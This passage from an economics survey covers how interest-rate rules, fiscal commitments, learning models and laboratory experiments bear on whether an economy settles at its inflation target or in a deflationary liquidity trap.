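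A firm might expect other firms to raise prices enough to push inflation above the range. It knows that the bank will respond with a much higher interest rate and that slow money growth will bring inflation down next period. The real interest rate will therefore jump and cause a recession, which lowers the firm's costs, so its best price is below the one it expects the others to set. Every firm reasons the same way, so a forecast of high inflation produces low inflation and is not self-consistent.

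Here the response function is defined for every forecast, including those that turn out wrong. This is not true in Cochrane's model, because each household receives a fixed quantity of goods. Output cannot fall and the real interest rate cannot rise, so no consistent outcome exists if firms set high prices. Christiano and Takahashi agree that in such an economy their promise would be a threat that could not be carried out.

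Taxes illustrate the difference between a promise a government can always keep and one it cannot. Suppose people supply $1-\tau$ units of labour at a tax rate $\tau$, so revenue is $\tau(1-\tau)$. A government that must spend 0.16 can tax at 20%, with labour of 0.8, or at 80%, with labour of 0.2. If it promised to tax at 20% whatever happens and people supplied only 0.2, it would collect 0.04 and could not pay for its spending, so it could not keep the promise. If spending can adjust, it can keep the promise. Each person then supplies 0.8 whatever the others do, which rules out the outcome with the 80% tax.

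This answers the dilemma, since the excluded forecast leads to a recession instead of to no equilibrium. It also requires people to believe something less strange, because the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker did accept a deep recession to bring inflation down in the early 1980s. But Christiano and Takahashi prove their result in a simpler model, because a global analysis of the New Keynesian model appears infeasible for now. Their account of firms' reasoning also covers only high inflation. A switch to money growth works against deflation only with the right fiscal policy, at least in the model of Benhabib and colleagues.

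The width of the range matters too. Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe proposed that the bank make a similar switch whenever inflation departs at all from the desired rate. Christiano and Takahashi show that tiny pricing mistakes by a few firms would then trigger the switch, which could be harmful if the demand for money is unstable.

### A longer spell at zero

Duarte (2016), in *How to Escape a Liquidity Trap with Interest Rate Rules*, looks for a purely monetary remedy, with passive taxes. In the paper's continuous-time New Keynesian model, weak demand holds the interest rate at zero for a known period. The central bank promises to keep the rate at zero until a "liftoff" date, and to postpone that date far enough if people's forecasts of inflation or output worsen. It also promises not to follow the Taylor principle after liftoff.

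Giving up the Taylor principle removes the second steady state. With a coefficient of 0.5, the rule in the worked example sets an interest rate of 2% when inflation is −2%. That is well above the Fisher line, so the rule and the line no longer cross there. But under a passive rule many paths lead back to the target, and the central bank has to take them into account when it chooses a liftoff date.

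After liftoff, the economy returns to the target only from certain combinations of inflation and output, which form a line on a graph. From anywhere else, both move away from the target without limit. If liftoff comes at a fixed date, many starting points bring the economy to the line on that date, so there are many equilibria. The bank can avoid this by letting the date depend on where the economy starts.

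Duarte's simplest rule uses only three possible liftoff dates. If inflation and output start where the bank wants them, the bank lifts off at the best date, $t^*$. If they start at another point from which the economy would also be on the line at $t^*$, the bank waits until $t^*+1$. At most one of these other paths is on the line at both dates, and for that one the bank waits until $t^*+2$. Only the desired path then remains bounded. A more practical version keeps to the zero floor throughout and delays liftoff by at least a minimum time that depends on inflation and output.

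Duarte still rules out paths because they explode, the step that Cochrane rejects. Duarte replies that in this model output explodes whenever inflation does, so the explosions are not merely nominal. This defence is fair within the model, but the model's linear price-setting equation is unlikely to hold at extreme rates of inflation. The result also assumes perfect foresight, which excludes sunspots. Duarte suggests that the central bank could return to the Taylor principle if a sunspot appeared.

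In August 2011 the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep rates near zero at least until mid-2013. Duarte proves that promising a fixed date can produce either the best path or a unique one, but can do both only in a special case. In 2012 the Fed instead tied raising rates to unemployment of 6.5% and projected inflation of 2.5%. Duarte considers this a large improvement, but finds that the timing of the increase must also depend on past conditions. One practical addition would be to wait until inflation had averaged more than 1.5% over the previous year.

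### Making up for lost inflation

Under a price-level target, the central bank announces a path for the price level, such as a rise of 2% a year, and promises to make up any shortfall. Holden found that only one path then returns to the target. Ambler and Lam (2016), in *Inflation Targeting, Price-Level Targeting, the Zero Lower Bound, and Indeterminacy*, ask whether the economy could never return to the target. In their New Keynesian model, the only true steady state has prices on their target path, and it is locally determinate even if the bank responds only weakly. They found no exception in 50,000 random sets of parameter values.

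The simple Fisher model shows why a weak response is enough, and also what remains. Let $g_t$ be the percentage gap between prices and their target path, and let the rule be

$$i_t = \max\{0,\; 4 + 0.5\,g_t\}.$$

Above the floor, next period's inflation is $2 + 0.5\,g_t$, so $g_{t+1} = 1.5\,g_t$. The gap grows for any positive coefficient, which makes the target locally determinate. But if prices start 0.1% below their path, the interest rate reaches zero in period 11, and prices fall by 2% a year from then on. The gap widens by four points a year and the formula gives ever lower rates, but the actual rate stays at zero, so the growing gap affects nothing else. Ambler and Lam find the same situation in their larger model and call it a "quasi steady state".

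Adding shocks to the model removes the path of permanent deflation. If people expect that some shock will eventually lift the economy off the interest-rate floor, they also expect the central bank to make up the whole inflation shortfall afterwards. Inflation then averages 2% over time, so a forecast of permanent deflation is wrong. People must believe both that the shock will come and that the bank will keep its promise, which becomes harder the longer the trap lasts. After ten years of 2% deflation, prices would be about a third below the path implied by 2% inflation. Closing the gap over another ten years would take inflation of about 6% a year.

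### Surpluses that ignore the price level

The fiscal theory of the price level starts from government debt instead of the interest rate. The government announces a path of real budget surpluses that does not depend on prices. The real value of its debt must then equal the present value of those surpluses:

$$\frac{B}{P} = \text{present value of real surpluses},$$

where $B$ is the debt in dollars and $P$ is the price level.

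Suppose the government owes 100 dollars in bonds, and its future surpluses are worth 100 baskets of goods today. A basket must then cost one dollar. If it cost 90 cents, the bonds would buy 111 baskets, although future taxes will take only 100. Households would try to spend the difference, which would drive prices up. If a basket cost 1.10 dollars, the bonds would buy only 91 baskets, and households would cut their spending until prices fell. Cochrane compares this to the way expected dividends determine the price of a share.

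This removes every path except the one that starts at the right price level. The transversality condition rules out the other paths by limiting real wealth, so Cochrane can accept this argument while rejecting the claim that an active rule excludes explosive inflation. The central bank can still set the interest rate, which determines expected inflation through the Fisher equation, and even a constant interest rate leaves only one equilibrium.

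That equilibrium need not be the one in which inflation stays at the target. If the surpluses imply inflation of 1.9% in the first period and the interest-rate rule is active, the only equilibrium is the one in which inflation falls to −2%. The theory is therefore combined with a passive rule, under which inflation moves from 1.9% back towards 2%.

An active rule selects one path by making the others eventually explode, whereas the debt equation must hold at every moment. Khorrami and Mendo find that the debt equation therefore also rules out their equilibria with self-fulfilling volatility. It can rule out paths only if people believe that the government would not raise taxes if deflation made its debt more valuable. In Piergallini's model, even a slight response of surpluses to debt is enough to produce many paths.

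### Promises that never come due

Each of these remedies depends on a commitment about events that never occur if people believe it. If people believe the fiscal commitment, they never see the deficits of the trap, and if they believe the other promises, they never see the threatened recession or the postponed liftoff. They therefore cannot learn from experience whether the government or the central bank would keep its word.

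The same difficulty applies to the Taylor principle itself. Cochrane adds a disturbance $u_t$ to the interest-rate rule, of which a share $\rho$ carries over from one period to the next. With inflation measured from target, the model becomes

$$E_t\pi_{t+1} = \phi\,\pi_t + u_t,$$

and the only path that stays bounded is $\pi_t = -u_t/(\phi-\rho)$. Expected inflation next period is then $\rho\,\pi_t$, so the interest rate moves by $\rho$ points for each point of inflation. If $\phi$ is 1.5 and $\rho$ is 0.8, an economist who estimates the rule from the data will find a coefficient of 0.8 and conclude that an active bank is passive.

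Estimates by Clarida, Galí and Gertler put the American coefficient below one before 1980 and above one afterwards. Many economists took this as evidence that a switch to active policy had ended the inflation of the 1970s. Cochrane objects that the estimates support this conclusion only if the Federal Reserve would respond to a departure from the equilibrium path just as it responds to movements along it. Economists cannot test that assumption with the data. They also cannot tell from the data in general whether taxes adjust to prices or prices adjust to expected taxes, because the debt equation holds either way.

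Price-level targeting is a partial exception. Ordinary shocks push prices off the target path, so people can watch the central bank make up small shortfalls. But they can see it make up the shortfall from a decade of deflation only if its promise to do so has already failed to prevent that deflation.

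## Which solution forecasters reach by learning

Models of learning drop the perfect-foresight assumption that people already know which path the economy is on. Instead, people forecast with a rule, their forecasts affect the outcome, and they revise the rule in response to their errors. If this process converges to one self-consistent forecast and moves away from another, economists have a reason to expect the first, even if no government has promised to rule out the second. McCallum, who also prefers solutions with the fewest state variables, relies on learning to discard explosive inflation.

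### The test in one dimension

Suppose people forecast the same inflation rate, $a$, for every future period. Each period they move the forecast by a fraction $\gamma$ of their latest error:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,[\,T(a_t) - a_t\,].$$

Here $T$ is the response function, which gives the inflation that results when everyone forecasts $a$, and $\gamma$ is called the gain. A gain of $1/t$ makes the forecast a simple average of all past inflation, whereas a constant gain puts more weight on recent periods.

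Near a steady state, $T$ is approximately a straight line with slope $T'$. One revision then multiplies the forecast's distance from the steady state by

$$1 - \gamma\,(1 - T').$$

If the gain is small, the distance shrinks when $T'$ is below one and grows when it is above one. As the gain approaches zero, the steps merge into the continuous movement

$$\frac{da}{d\tau} = T(a) - a,$$

where $\tau$ is an artificial time that measures accumulated revisions instead of quarters. A steady state is E-stable if this equation leads back to it from every nearby forecast. In one dimension that means $T' < 1$. Muth's crop market, with its downward-sloping response function, always passes.

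In the simple Fisher model, lenders who forecast $a$ require an interest rate of $r + a$. Today's inflation must be the rate at which the central bank's rule $R$ delivers that interest rate, so $R(\pi) = r + a$. The slope of the response function is therefore

$$T' = \frac{1}{R'(\pi)}.$$

The target steady state passes the test because the rule is active there, meaning its slope is above one. The rule is passive at the unintended steady state, so that steady state fails.

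The smooth rule with the American calibration shows both cases. In percent, the rule is $R = 6\,e^{(\pi-4.2)/4}$ and the real interest rate is 1.8, which gives $T(a) = 4.2 + 4\ln\frac{1.8+a}{6}$. The slope of $T$ is 0.67 at the target and 1.6 at the unintended steady state.

| Forecast | Inflation that results | Next revision |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 5.25 | down |
| 4.2 | 4.20 | none |
| 3.0 | 3.31 | up |
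| 1.0 | 1.15 | up |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | down |
| 0.0 | −0.62 | down |
| −1.0 | −3.86 | down |

A forecast that starts above 0.7% moves to the target, and one that starts below 0.7% keeps falling. With the kinked rule of the worked example, the unintended steady state of −2% is even less stable, because a forecast of −1.9% produces inflation of −0.6%.

This reverses the result under perfect foresight, where the target repels nearby paths and the unintended steady state attracts them. The results differ because the two maps are inverses of each other. On a perfect-foresight path, deviations from the target grow by a factor of 1.5 each period. For learners, the forecast determines today's inflation, so today's deviation is the forecast's deviation divided by 1.5. On the perfect-foresight path from 1.9% to −2%, people forecast 1.85% in period 0 and 1.78% in period 1. A learner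 who forecasts 1.85% sees inflation of 1.9% and revises the forecast up.

Learning can be slow even when a solution passes the test. With a gain of $1/t$ and a slope of 0.67, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data. People who have averaged ten years of inflation data would need another seventy years of data to halve their error. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen (2024), in *Slow Learning*, argue that convergence can be slow enough to make policy analysis based on rational expectations very misleading.

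### The boundary between recovery and a deflationary spiral

In the simple model, once pessimistic learners forecast inflation below −1.8%, the Fisher equation requires a negative interest rate. The rule never sets one, so the model has no outcome. *Liquidity Traps, Learning and Stagnation* (Evans, Guse and Honkapohja, 2006) uses a discrete-time relative of the sticky-price model in *The Perils of Taylor Rules*. In the 2006 model, output can fall as well as prices. People estimate average inflation and average consumption from past data and use both as forecasts.

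With two forecasts, stability under learning requires both eigenvalues of the system of revisions to be negative. When prices are almost flexible, one eigenvalue is close to −1 and the other is close to $T' - 1$, as in the one-dimensional case. Evans and colleagues prove that the target is then stable under learning and the unintended steady state is a saddle. For stickier prices, they rely on numerical examples.

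The unintended steady state was also a saddle under perfect foresight, but people could then choose a starting point on the curve leading into it. Learners inherit their starting beliefs from past data, so the economy does not converge to that steady state unless those beliefs happen to lie exactly on the curve.

When beliefs are moderately pessimistic and on the near side of the curve, the central bank's rate cuts bring inflation and consumption back up. On the far side, people expect so much deflation that real interest rates stay high even though the nominal rate is close to zero. They spend less, firms cut prices, and both inflation and consumption turn out lower than people had forecast. People then lower their forecasts, which makes the next round worse. Evans and colleagues call this a deflationary spiral. It is not an equilibrium path in the sense used so far, because the forecasts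 are wrong in every period.

More aggressive rate cuts do not remove the boundary. If the bank cuts its rate almost to zero as soon as inflation falls below some threshold, and the threshold is high enough, the original unintended steady state disappears, but another appears at a lower inflation rate, again with spirals beyond it. In the journal version, Evans, Guse and Honkapohja (2008) recommend that monetary and fiscal policy together guarantee a minimum rate of inflation, and find that guaranteeing a minimum level of output is not enough. The model in Evans and Honkapohja (2005), *Policy Interaction, Expectations and the Liquidity Trap*, has a similar slide, which stops at a lower inflation floor because the central bank switches to an aggressive money-supply rule.

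In Evans, Honkapohja and Mitra (2022), *Expectations, stagnation, and fiscal policy*, the deflationary spiral ends at a third steady state, where private consumption is zero, output equals government purchases, and prices fall by about 35% a quarter. The article does not suggest that any economy has been in this state, but it is E-stable, as the target is, and attracts beliefs that have crossed the boundary.

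Simulations show that the margin can be narrow. Each starts at the target with a sudden fall in the output that people expect at all future dates, and the economy then evolves through ordinary shocks and learning. Each row of the table reports 100 simulations with unchanged policy.

| Initial fall in expected output | Returned to target | Fell into stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.200% | 100 | 0 |
| 0.250% | 69 | 31 |
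| 0.255% | 15 | 85 |
| 0.258% | 1 | 99 |
| 0.260% | 0 | 100 |

These percentages depend on the calibration. The boundary is about 1.2% below normal output in the version without random shocks, which also makes different assumptions about the interest rates people expect in the distant future.

Policymakers would find it hard to tell which side of the boundary they were on. Two economies that start just on either side of it stay close together for a long time, with output forecasts improving and inflation forecasts falling in both. They separate only near the unintended steady state. So the unintended steady state still affects the economy, even though nobody learns to stay there.

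### A single learnable equilibrium at the floor

Learning may also determine which solution forecasters reach when a fall in demand has pushed the interest rate to zero. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen (2016), in *Does the New Keynesian Model Have a Uniqueness Problem?*, study a shock that continues each quarter with probability 0.75 and does not return once it ends. The linear version of their model has one solution, while the full version has two, both with the interest rate at zero.

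In the milder equilibrium, quarterly inflation drops by 1.5 percentage points when the shock arrives and consumption falls by about 6%. In the severe one, inflation drops by 7.25 points and consumption by more than 23%. The policy advice also differs, because an extra dollar of government spending raises output by more than two dollars in the milder equilibrium but lowers it in the severe one.

To see which equilibrium people could learn, consider a firm setting its price. If it expects other firms to charge little, it expects low inflation and, with the nominal rate stuck at zero, a high real interest rate. It therefore expects households to spend less and wages to be low, so it also charges little. Christiano and colleagues plot the price the firm chooses against the price it expects others to choose. The curve crosses the 45-degree line at each equilibrium.

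The same one-dimensional test applies here, with prices in place of inflation. At the milder equilibrium the curve has a slope below one, so when firms expect prices slightly below the equilibrium, the prices they set are closer to it than the prices they expected. At the severe equilibrium the slope is above one, because consumption reacts much more strongly to a change in inflation when inflation is already very low. Beliefs that start between the two equilibria move up to the milder one.

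Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the severe equilibrium as a mathematical curiosity. When they vary how firms pay for price changes, the number of equilibria at the floor also varies, but people can learn exactly one in each case. The 2018 version of *Does the New Keynesian Model Have a Uniqueness Problem?* reports that the same equilibrium is the only one that passes the E-stability test.

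Their result depends on what people already know. Households and firms have correct expectations about the economy after the shock, and in the simulations they expect it to return to target. They have to learn only what happens while the shock lasts. Each quarter they observe actual inflation and consumption and also how both would have varied with the existing spread of prices, which helps them a lot. Christiano and colleagues call this assumption "heroic", along with the assumption that households can solve the firms' pricing problem.

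The outcome also depends on starting beliefs. If people begin slightly more pessimistic than they would be in the severe equilibrium, Christiano and colleagues find no learning path on which consumption and prices satisfy the model's ordinary conditions. Only the milder equilibrium is stable under small mistakes, but an economy at the floor is not guaranteed to reach it.

### Learning from other people

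Households may copy their neighbours' opinions instead of calculating averages. *Learning to live in a liquidity trap* (Arifovic, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2018) simulates 300 people in a New Keynesian model with an active rule and a zero floor. The real interest rate that would keep output at its normal level switches between a high and a low value. Each person holds four numbers, the inflation and output they associate with each value.

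Every quarter, some pairs of people swap parts of their beliefs, and each number in a person's beliefs has a 10% chance of changing at random. Finally, people meet in pairs and compare how well their beliefs would have forecast all past inflation and output. For each variable, both adopt the belief that would have forecast it better.

The inflation target is zero, and in the trap prices fall by about 4% a year. In the main experiment, the economy spends 100 quarters in the trap before large random disturbances scatter everyone's beliefs. In each of 1,000 simulations, beliefs returned to near the trap and were still there 1,000 quarters later. The target was just as stable when the initial history came from the target instead.

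In a harsher test, Arifovic and colleagues replaced everyone's beliefs with those that would be correct at the inflation target, but the economy still returned to the trap. When someone's belief happened to shift toward deflation, it fit the previous 25 years better than the beliefs of neighbours who expected stable prices, so it spread. Once enough people held it, deflation returned and confirmed it.

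The result depends on scoring forecasts by counting all past errors equally, so that a single quarter matters less as the record grows. When people give recent errors more weight, or look only at a fixed number of past quarters, the trap can become impossible to learn. Arifovic and colleagues checked that their result survives more frequent random changes and a larger population, but they acknowledge little evidence on what these settings should be.

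The simulations show how a trap could persist after a generation of deflation, but not how an economy with a long history of inflation on target would enter one. *Social Learning and Monetary Policy at the Effective Lower Bound* (Arifovic, Grimaud and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question more directly. In its model of the years after the 2008 recession, expectations can become unanchored and settle on persistent paths below target. The central bank may reduce the harm by announcing its target or its own inflation forecasts.

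### Forecasting with a neural network

A simple average cannot represent an economy that behaves one way in normal times and another at the floor. In Ashwin, Beaudry and Ellison (2024), *Neural Network Learning for Nonlinear Economies*, people forecast with a neural network, a formula flexible enough to approximate any continuous relationship. The network computes several weighted sums of current conditions, replaces each negative sum with zero, and combines the results into a forecast using a second set of weights. Replacing negative sums with zero puts kinks in the forecast, so its slope can change where the central bank's behaviour changes.

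People adjust the weights by gradient descent. After each forecast error, every weight moves slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. If $\theta$ is the list of weights and the steps shrink as $1/t$, the average movement follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tau} = h(\theta),$$

where $h(\theta)$ is the expected revision when everyone forecasts with the weights $\theta$. An equilibrium is learnable if $h$ is zero there and every eigenvalue of its matrix of derivatives has a negative real part. For a network that consists of a single constant, this reduces to the condition $T' < 1$. The data depend on the forecasts, as they do when a company retrains a deployed predictor, so the process can push the weights away from an equilibrium even though each step reduces the latest error.

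Ashwin and colleagues work out by hand a case in which the central bank ignores inflation inside a target range and reacts strongly outside it. A shock takes one of six values and keeps its current value with probability $p$. For one set of parameter values, a one-point rise in expected inflation raises actual inflation by two points inside the range and by a third of a point outside it. People can therefore learn the equilibrium in which inflation is sometimes inside the range only if the economy leaves the range often enough, which here requires $p$ to be below about 0.29.

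If the shock is very persistent, learning leads instead to an equilibrium in which inflation is always outside the range. Several such equilibria may be learnable, and the starting weights determine which one people reach.

The same example has equilibria driven by sunspots, and people cannot learn any of them. A sunspot matters in equilibrium only if a change in how people respond to it is exactly self-fulfilling. Such a change produces no forecast error, so nothing brings beliefs back after a disturbance. In the formal test, the corresponding eigenvalue is zero.

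When Ashwin and colleagues add a zero lower bound to a standard New Keynesian model, training does not converge. Whenever the bound might bind in the future, each round of training makes beliefs more pessimistic, much as in the deflationary spirals of Evans, Guse and Honkapohja. Those three found the target stable, but they assumed that shocks stay within narrow limits, so people near the target have little reason to consider the bound.

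The model may also have no solution for the network to learn. Ascari and Mavroeidis showed that New Keynesian models with an active rule and a floor have no solution of the usual kind unless the shocks are limited in size. Without one, no network, however flexible, could settle on a self-consistent forecast. This would explain the growing pessimism, although Ashwin and colleagues attribute it to the instability of learning.

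### Three steady states, two resting places

To obtain an equilibrium that people can learn, Ashwin and colleagues start from the 2022 model with a stagnation steady state. They let households' spending habits carry over from one period to the next and have the government spend more as inflation falls:

$$g = \frac{\bar g}{1 + e^{k(\pi - \pi^*)}}.$$

Government spending is half its maximum $\bar g$ when inflation is on target and rises toward $\bar g$ in a deep deflation, which keeps output from falling below a minimum level. The model has three steady states: the target, the familiar unintended steady state and stagnation. People's networks use last period's output and government spending, and shocks to productivity and preferences, to make the two forecasts that households and firms need.

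Training now converges to a solution in which the economy spends long periods near the target or near stagnation, and shocks occasionally move it between them. It rarely stays close to the unintended steady state in the middle. Near the target, inflation settles slightly below the target because firms hold back price increases in case the economy falls into stagnation. Near stagnation, inflation settles slightly above its steady-state level because firms set higher prices in case the economy returns to the target.

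The size of the shocks determines whether the economy moves between resting places. When Ashwin and colleagues reduce the shocks in their numerical examples, the economy always fluctuates around the same resting place. Someone who observed only this calm economy would see no sign of another.

The network's flexibility does not seem to drive these dynamics. A forerunner, *The Unattractiveness of Indeterminate Dynamic Equilibria* (Ashwin, Beaudry and Ellison, 2021), studied a simpler model with three steady states, in which infinitely many perfect-foresight paths converge to the middle one. When people learned with a neural network, the middle steady state repelled the economy. The economy behaved almost identically when they used ordinary adaptive learning. Their forecast errors were slightly predictable under adaptive learning but not with the network, so the network's forecasts passed a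 demanding test of rational expectations.

That study simulated 100,000 periods between revisions of the weights, or 25,000 years if a period is a quarter. The result therefore shows where repeated training ends up, but is little evidence of how quickly people in a real economy would get there.

The movement between resting places can also mislead economists who look for sunspots in data. Ashwin and colleagues generated 10,000 periods of data from a learnable equilibrium without sunspots in their model with a target range. They applied a standard test that compares a linear model driven partly by sunspots with one without them. When past output had a strong effect on current output, the test favoured sunspots by odds of about 20 to 1.

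### Why the results differ

Ashwin and colleagues cite Christiano and his co-authors for the claim that the unintended steady state is no concern because people cannot learn it. In the simulations by Ashwin and colleagues, people cannot learn it either, but beliefs can still grow ever more pessimistic, or the economy can spend long periods near stagnation. The results differ mainly because the two groups make different assumptions about what people know about the future.

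The linear three-equation model, with parameter values from Mertens and Ravn, shows how much it matters that people know the economy will return to target when the shock ends. If they know this, they have to learn only inflation and output while it lasts, and their forecast errors affect spending only in proportion to the probability $p$ that the shock will continue. When the interest rate is at its floor, the combination of errors that feeds back most strongly is multiplied by $1.92\,p$ in the next outcome.

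Beliefs converge to the solution at the floor when $p = 0.4$, where the factor is 0.77, but move away from it when $p = 0.7$, where the factor is 1.35. The factor reaches one at $p = 0.52$, which is also the threshold between an ordinary slump and a self-fulfilling trap. Christiano and colleagues use a persistence of 0.75, but prices in their model respond more slowly to demand, which raises the threshold, so forecasters can still learn the milder equilibrium.

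Certainty about the recovery thus dampens every mistake. In the model of Ashwin and colleagues, shocks recur and people must also learn how the economy behaves in normal times. If they fear another spell at the floor, pessimism about that spell lowers their forecasts for normal times, which makes the spell worse. Assuming people know that a shock will never return is reasonable for a single crisis with an obvious end, but much harder to defend for Japan, where interest rates stayed near zero for decades.

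The models also differ in what happens below the unintended steady state. In the model of Christiano and his co-authors, no ordinary learning path follows from very pessimistic beliefs. In the 2006 model, such beliefs lead to an endless spiral. They lead to stagnation once government spending puts a floor under output. Adding this floor makes another equilibrium learnable without changing the interest-rate rule or the inflation target.

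Which solution forecasters reach depends on their learning algorithm, their initial beliefs and the size of the shocks. People who average past inflation leave the trap, but those who copy whoever has the best long-run record can stay in it. The copiers may also escape if they forget the distant past. Even where every plausible algorithm leads to the target, the path from 1.9% to −2% still satisfies every equation of the original model. Learning gives a reason to expect the target by adding an assumption about how people revise their forecasts, and experiments with human forecasters can test that assumption.

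## Evidence from experiments and from economies near zero interest rates

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants forecast inflation, and sometimes output, in a model economy run by a computer. Each period, the computer puts the group's average or median forecast into the model's equations and shows everyone the result. Participants earn more money for more accurate forecasts, so they have no financial reason to prefer high inflation to low. The experimenters know the response function and all the shocks, so they only need to observe how people forecast.

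### Nine spirals in fourteen groups

Hommes, Massaro and Salle (2015), in *Monetary and Fiscal Policy Design at the Zero Lower Bound*, ran such an experiment in Amsterdam with 168 people in 28 groups of six. They used the model economy in which Evans, Guse and Honkapohja had found a boundary between recovery and a deflationary spiral. The inflation target was 5%, and inflation in the unintended steady state was −1%. The central bank followed an active rule but cut its interest rate almost to zero whenever inflation fell below 1.6%. Participants knew roughly how the economy worked but did not see its equations.

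The random shocks were tiny, so a slump could come only from expectations. In half the groups, the instructions said that inflation in similar economies had ranged from −8% to 8%. People tend to start near the middle of such a range, which here meant 0% inflation and low output. The learning model predicts a spiral from that starting point. The other groups read about a milder history and started on the safe side of the boundary. In periods 8 to 10, these groups saw newspaper reports of gloomy expert opinion, which the instructions had said had no effect on the economy.

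When the central bank acted alone, five of the seven groups with the pessimistic history fell into a deflationary spiral, as did four of the seven that read the bad news. Inflation dropped below −20%, and output fell to less than half its normal level. In one of the four groups, the fall began before the news, when a participant tried to stop the group from moving toward the target.

In the remaining 14 groups, the government also raised its spending enough to keep inflation at about 1.6% whenever rate cuts failed to do so. This rule removes the unintended steady state, and none of the 14 groups spiralled. But in seven, inflation stayed low for a long time with interest rates at or near zero. Participants had seen inflation stop falling at about 1.6%, so they came to expect that level, and their forecasts were nearly correct. Hommes and colleagues call this an almost self-fulfilling equilibrium.

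In the laboratory spirals, inflation kept coming in below participants' forecasts, and they kept lowering those forecasts. On the slide from 1.9% to −2%, by contrast, every forecast is correct. No group settled at −1%. The results therefore support the learning models, but they do not show how often real economies cross the boundary, because the experimenters chose the histories and the news to push groups across it.

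### When a demand shock starts the slump

In *Stabilizing expectations at the zero lower bound*, Arifovic and Petersen (2017) used large falls in demand to push interest rates in their experimental economies to the lower bound. Participants overreacted to the shocks and to past data, and many of the economies fell into severe deflation. Announcing the central bank's inflation targets, in numbers or in words, did not make the crises shorter or milder. Anticipated government spending made the recessions less severe, but when the underlying shock faded slowly enough, neither monetary nor fiscal policy stabilized the economy. In an earlier version of the paper, *Escaping Expectations-Driven Liquidity Traps*, Petersen and Arifovic (2015) also found that a stronger initial recovery from the shock helped to stabilize expectations.

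Hommes and colleagues object that the shocks in this design carry over from one period to the next, which makes it hard to tell how much of a slump comes from expectations. The two experiments complement each other, since one isolates pessimism and the other is closer to the recession of 2008.

Kostyshyna, Petersen and Yang (2025), in *History-dependent monetary policy*, compared six policies, each with six groups of seven students. A fall in demand pushed the interest rate to its floor in period 20 and had faded by period 23. The students could read the model's equations, including the central bank's rule.

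The table compares the results with a simulation in which some forecasters are naive, meaning they expect last period's inflation and output to recur, while the others forecast rationally. The middle column gives the largest share of naive forecasters at which the simulated economy remains stable.

| What the central bank targets | Naive share tolerated | What happened after the shock |
|---|---|---|
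| Inflation | 100% | recovered in 4–5 periods |
| Inflation and output equally | 100% | recovered in 3–4 periods |
| Average inflation over 4 quarters | 100% | recovered, with some overshooting |
| Average inflation over 10 quarters | 100% | recovered, then inflation overshot strongly |
| The price level | 33% | all six groups spiralled |
| The level of nominal GDP | 45% | all six groups spiralled |

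Price-level targeting did worst in the laboratory, although Holden found, as did Ambler and Lam, that it does well when people forecast correctly. Participants mostly extended recent trends rather than expecting the bank to make up for lost inflation, so they expected more deflation. In the period after the shock, only 26% of those under the price-level target moved their forecasts in the direction a rational forecaster would have.

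The economy recovered quickly under inflation targeting, but the shock was brief and the bank responded much more strongly than under Taylor's rule, raising its rate by 5.5 points for each point of inflation and by 3 points for each percent of output. Hommes and colleagues found spirals under the same general type of rule when the responses were weaker and pessimism lasted longer.

### Publishing a forecast

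In a follow-up, Kostyshyna and colleagues kept the price-level target and the interest-rate rule but had the central bank publish projections of inflation and output. Five of six groups were highly stable, more so than under inflation targeting without projections. Participants moved their forecasts toward the published ones and paid less attention to recent trends.

Ahrens, Lustenhouwer and Tettamanzi (2022) studied deliberately biased projections in *The Stabilizing Effects of Publishing Strategic Central Bank Projections*. Participants saw the central bank's inflation projection before making their own forecasts, and gave it a large weight. When interest rates were at their floor, overly optimistic projections greatly reduced the risk of a deflationary spiral. Projections that were pure noise had no effect on stability, so giving people a common number is not enough to stabilize the economy.

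An optimistic projection can raise inflation and still turn out too high, and a central bank that is often wrong loses credibility. Ahrens and colleagues find that credibility makes projections more effective, but that a central bank does best by giving up some accuracy to influence the outcome.

Stating a goal seems to have less effect than forecasting the next step. Target announcements failed in Arifovic and Petersen's experiment. In *Escaping Secular Stagnation with Unconventional Monetary Policy*, Petersen and Rholes also found that permanently raising the inflation target did not end deflation, because participants did not believe the central bank could reach the target. Negative interest rates did end the deflation. This is consistent with the backward-looking forecasts in the other experiments, since participants could see lower rates raise spending.

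These experiments can show that people with money at stake do not forecast as perfect foresight requires, and which policies change that. But they all take the model's equations as given, so they cannot test whether those equations describe a real economy, where firms and households differ in what they know and have more at stake than the 21 euros that the Amsterdam participants earned on average.

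### Japan and the United States on one graph

Bullard plotted the central bank's interest rate against core consumer price inflation for the United States and Japan in each month from January 2002 to May 2010. Japan's inflation was between −1.5% and 0.5%, and its interest rates were mostly between zero and 0.5%. The American points all lie above and to the right of Japan's. When Bullard added a Fisher line and an active rule with a floor, Japan's points were near the unintended steady state and most of the American points were spread around the target.

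Bullard saw the graph as a reason to doubt the reassurance that learning models offer. If forecasters always leave the unintended steady state, it is hard to explain why Japan's large economy spent years near it. He had not seen a convincing argument that conditions in Japan were subtly different. The American point for May 2010 was closer to Japan's than any earlier American point, and the Federal Reserve had promised to keep its rate near zero for an extended period. That promise was meant to raise inflation, but it would also be consistent with an economy settling into deflation.

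The United States had recovered from an earlier scare about low inflation in 2003, when the Fed's interest rate was 1% and inflation was between 1% and 1.5%. The Fed said publicly that it was worried about inflation falling too low. The ten-year inflation rate implied by bond prices had averaged 1.74% before these statements and averaged 2.5% from 2004 to 2006. The United States did not follow Japan in the later episode either. Core inflation stayed positive throughout, and the Fed began to raise its rate in December 2015.

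The graph shows where each economy was, but not why. An economy in an ordinary slump, with its interest rate at the floor because demand is weak, would lie in the same corner of the graph as one in a self-fulfilling trap. The lines also depend on Bullard's choices, including using the same constant real interest rate for both countries.

### Estimating which regime a country was in

To distinguish between the two explanations, economists need a model of how shocks affect the economy under each. Aruoba, Cuba-Borda and Schorfheide (2018), in *Macroeconomic Dynamics Near the ZLB*, estimate a New Keynesian model in which a sunspot can move the economy between a regime near the inflation target and a deflation regime. A long deflation at zero interest rates could come from a run of unusually bad shocks in the first regime or from fairly ordinary shocks in the second. They infer the shocks required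 under each explanation and calculate how likely each regime was in each quarter.

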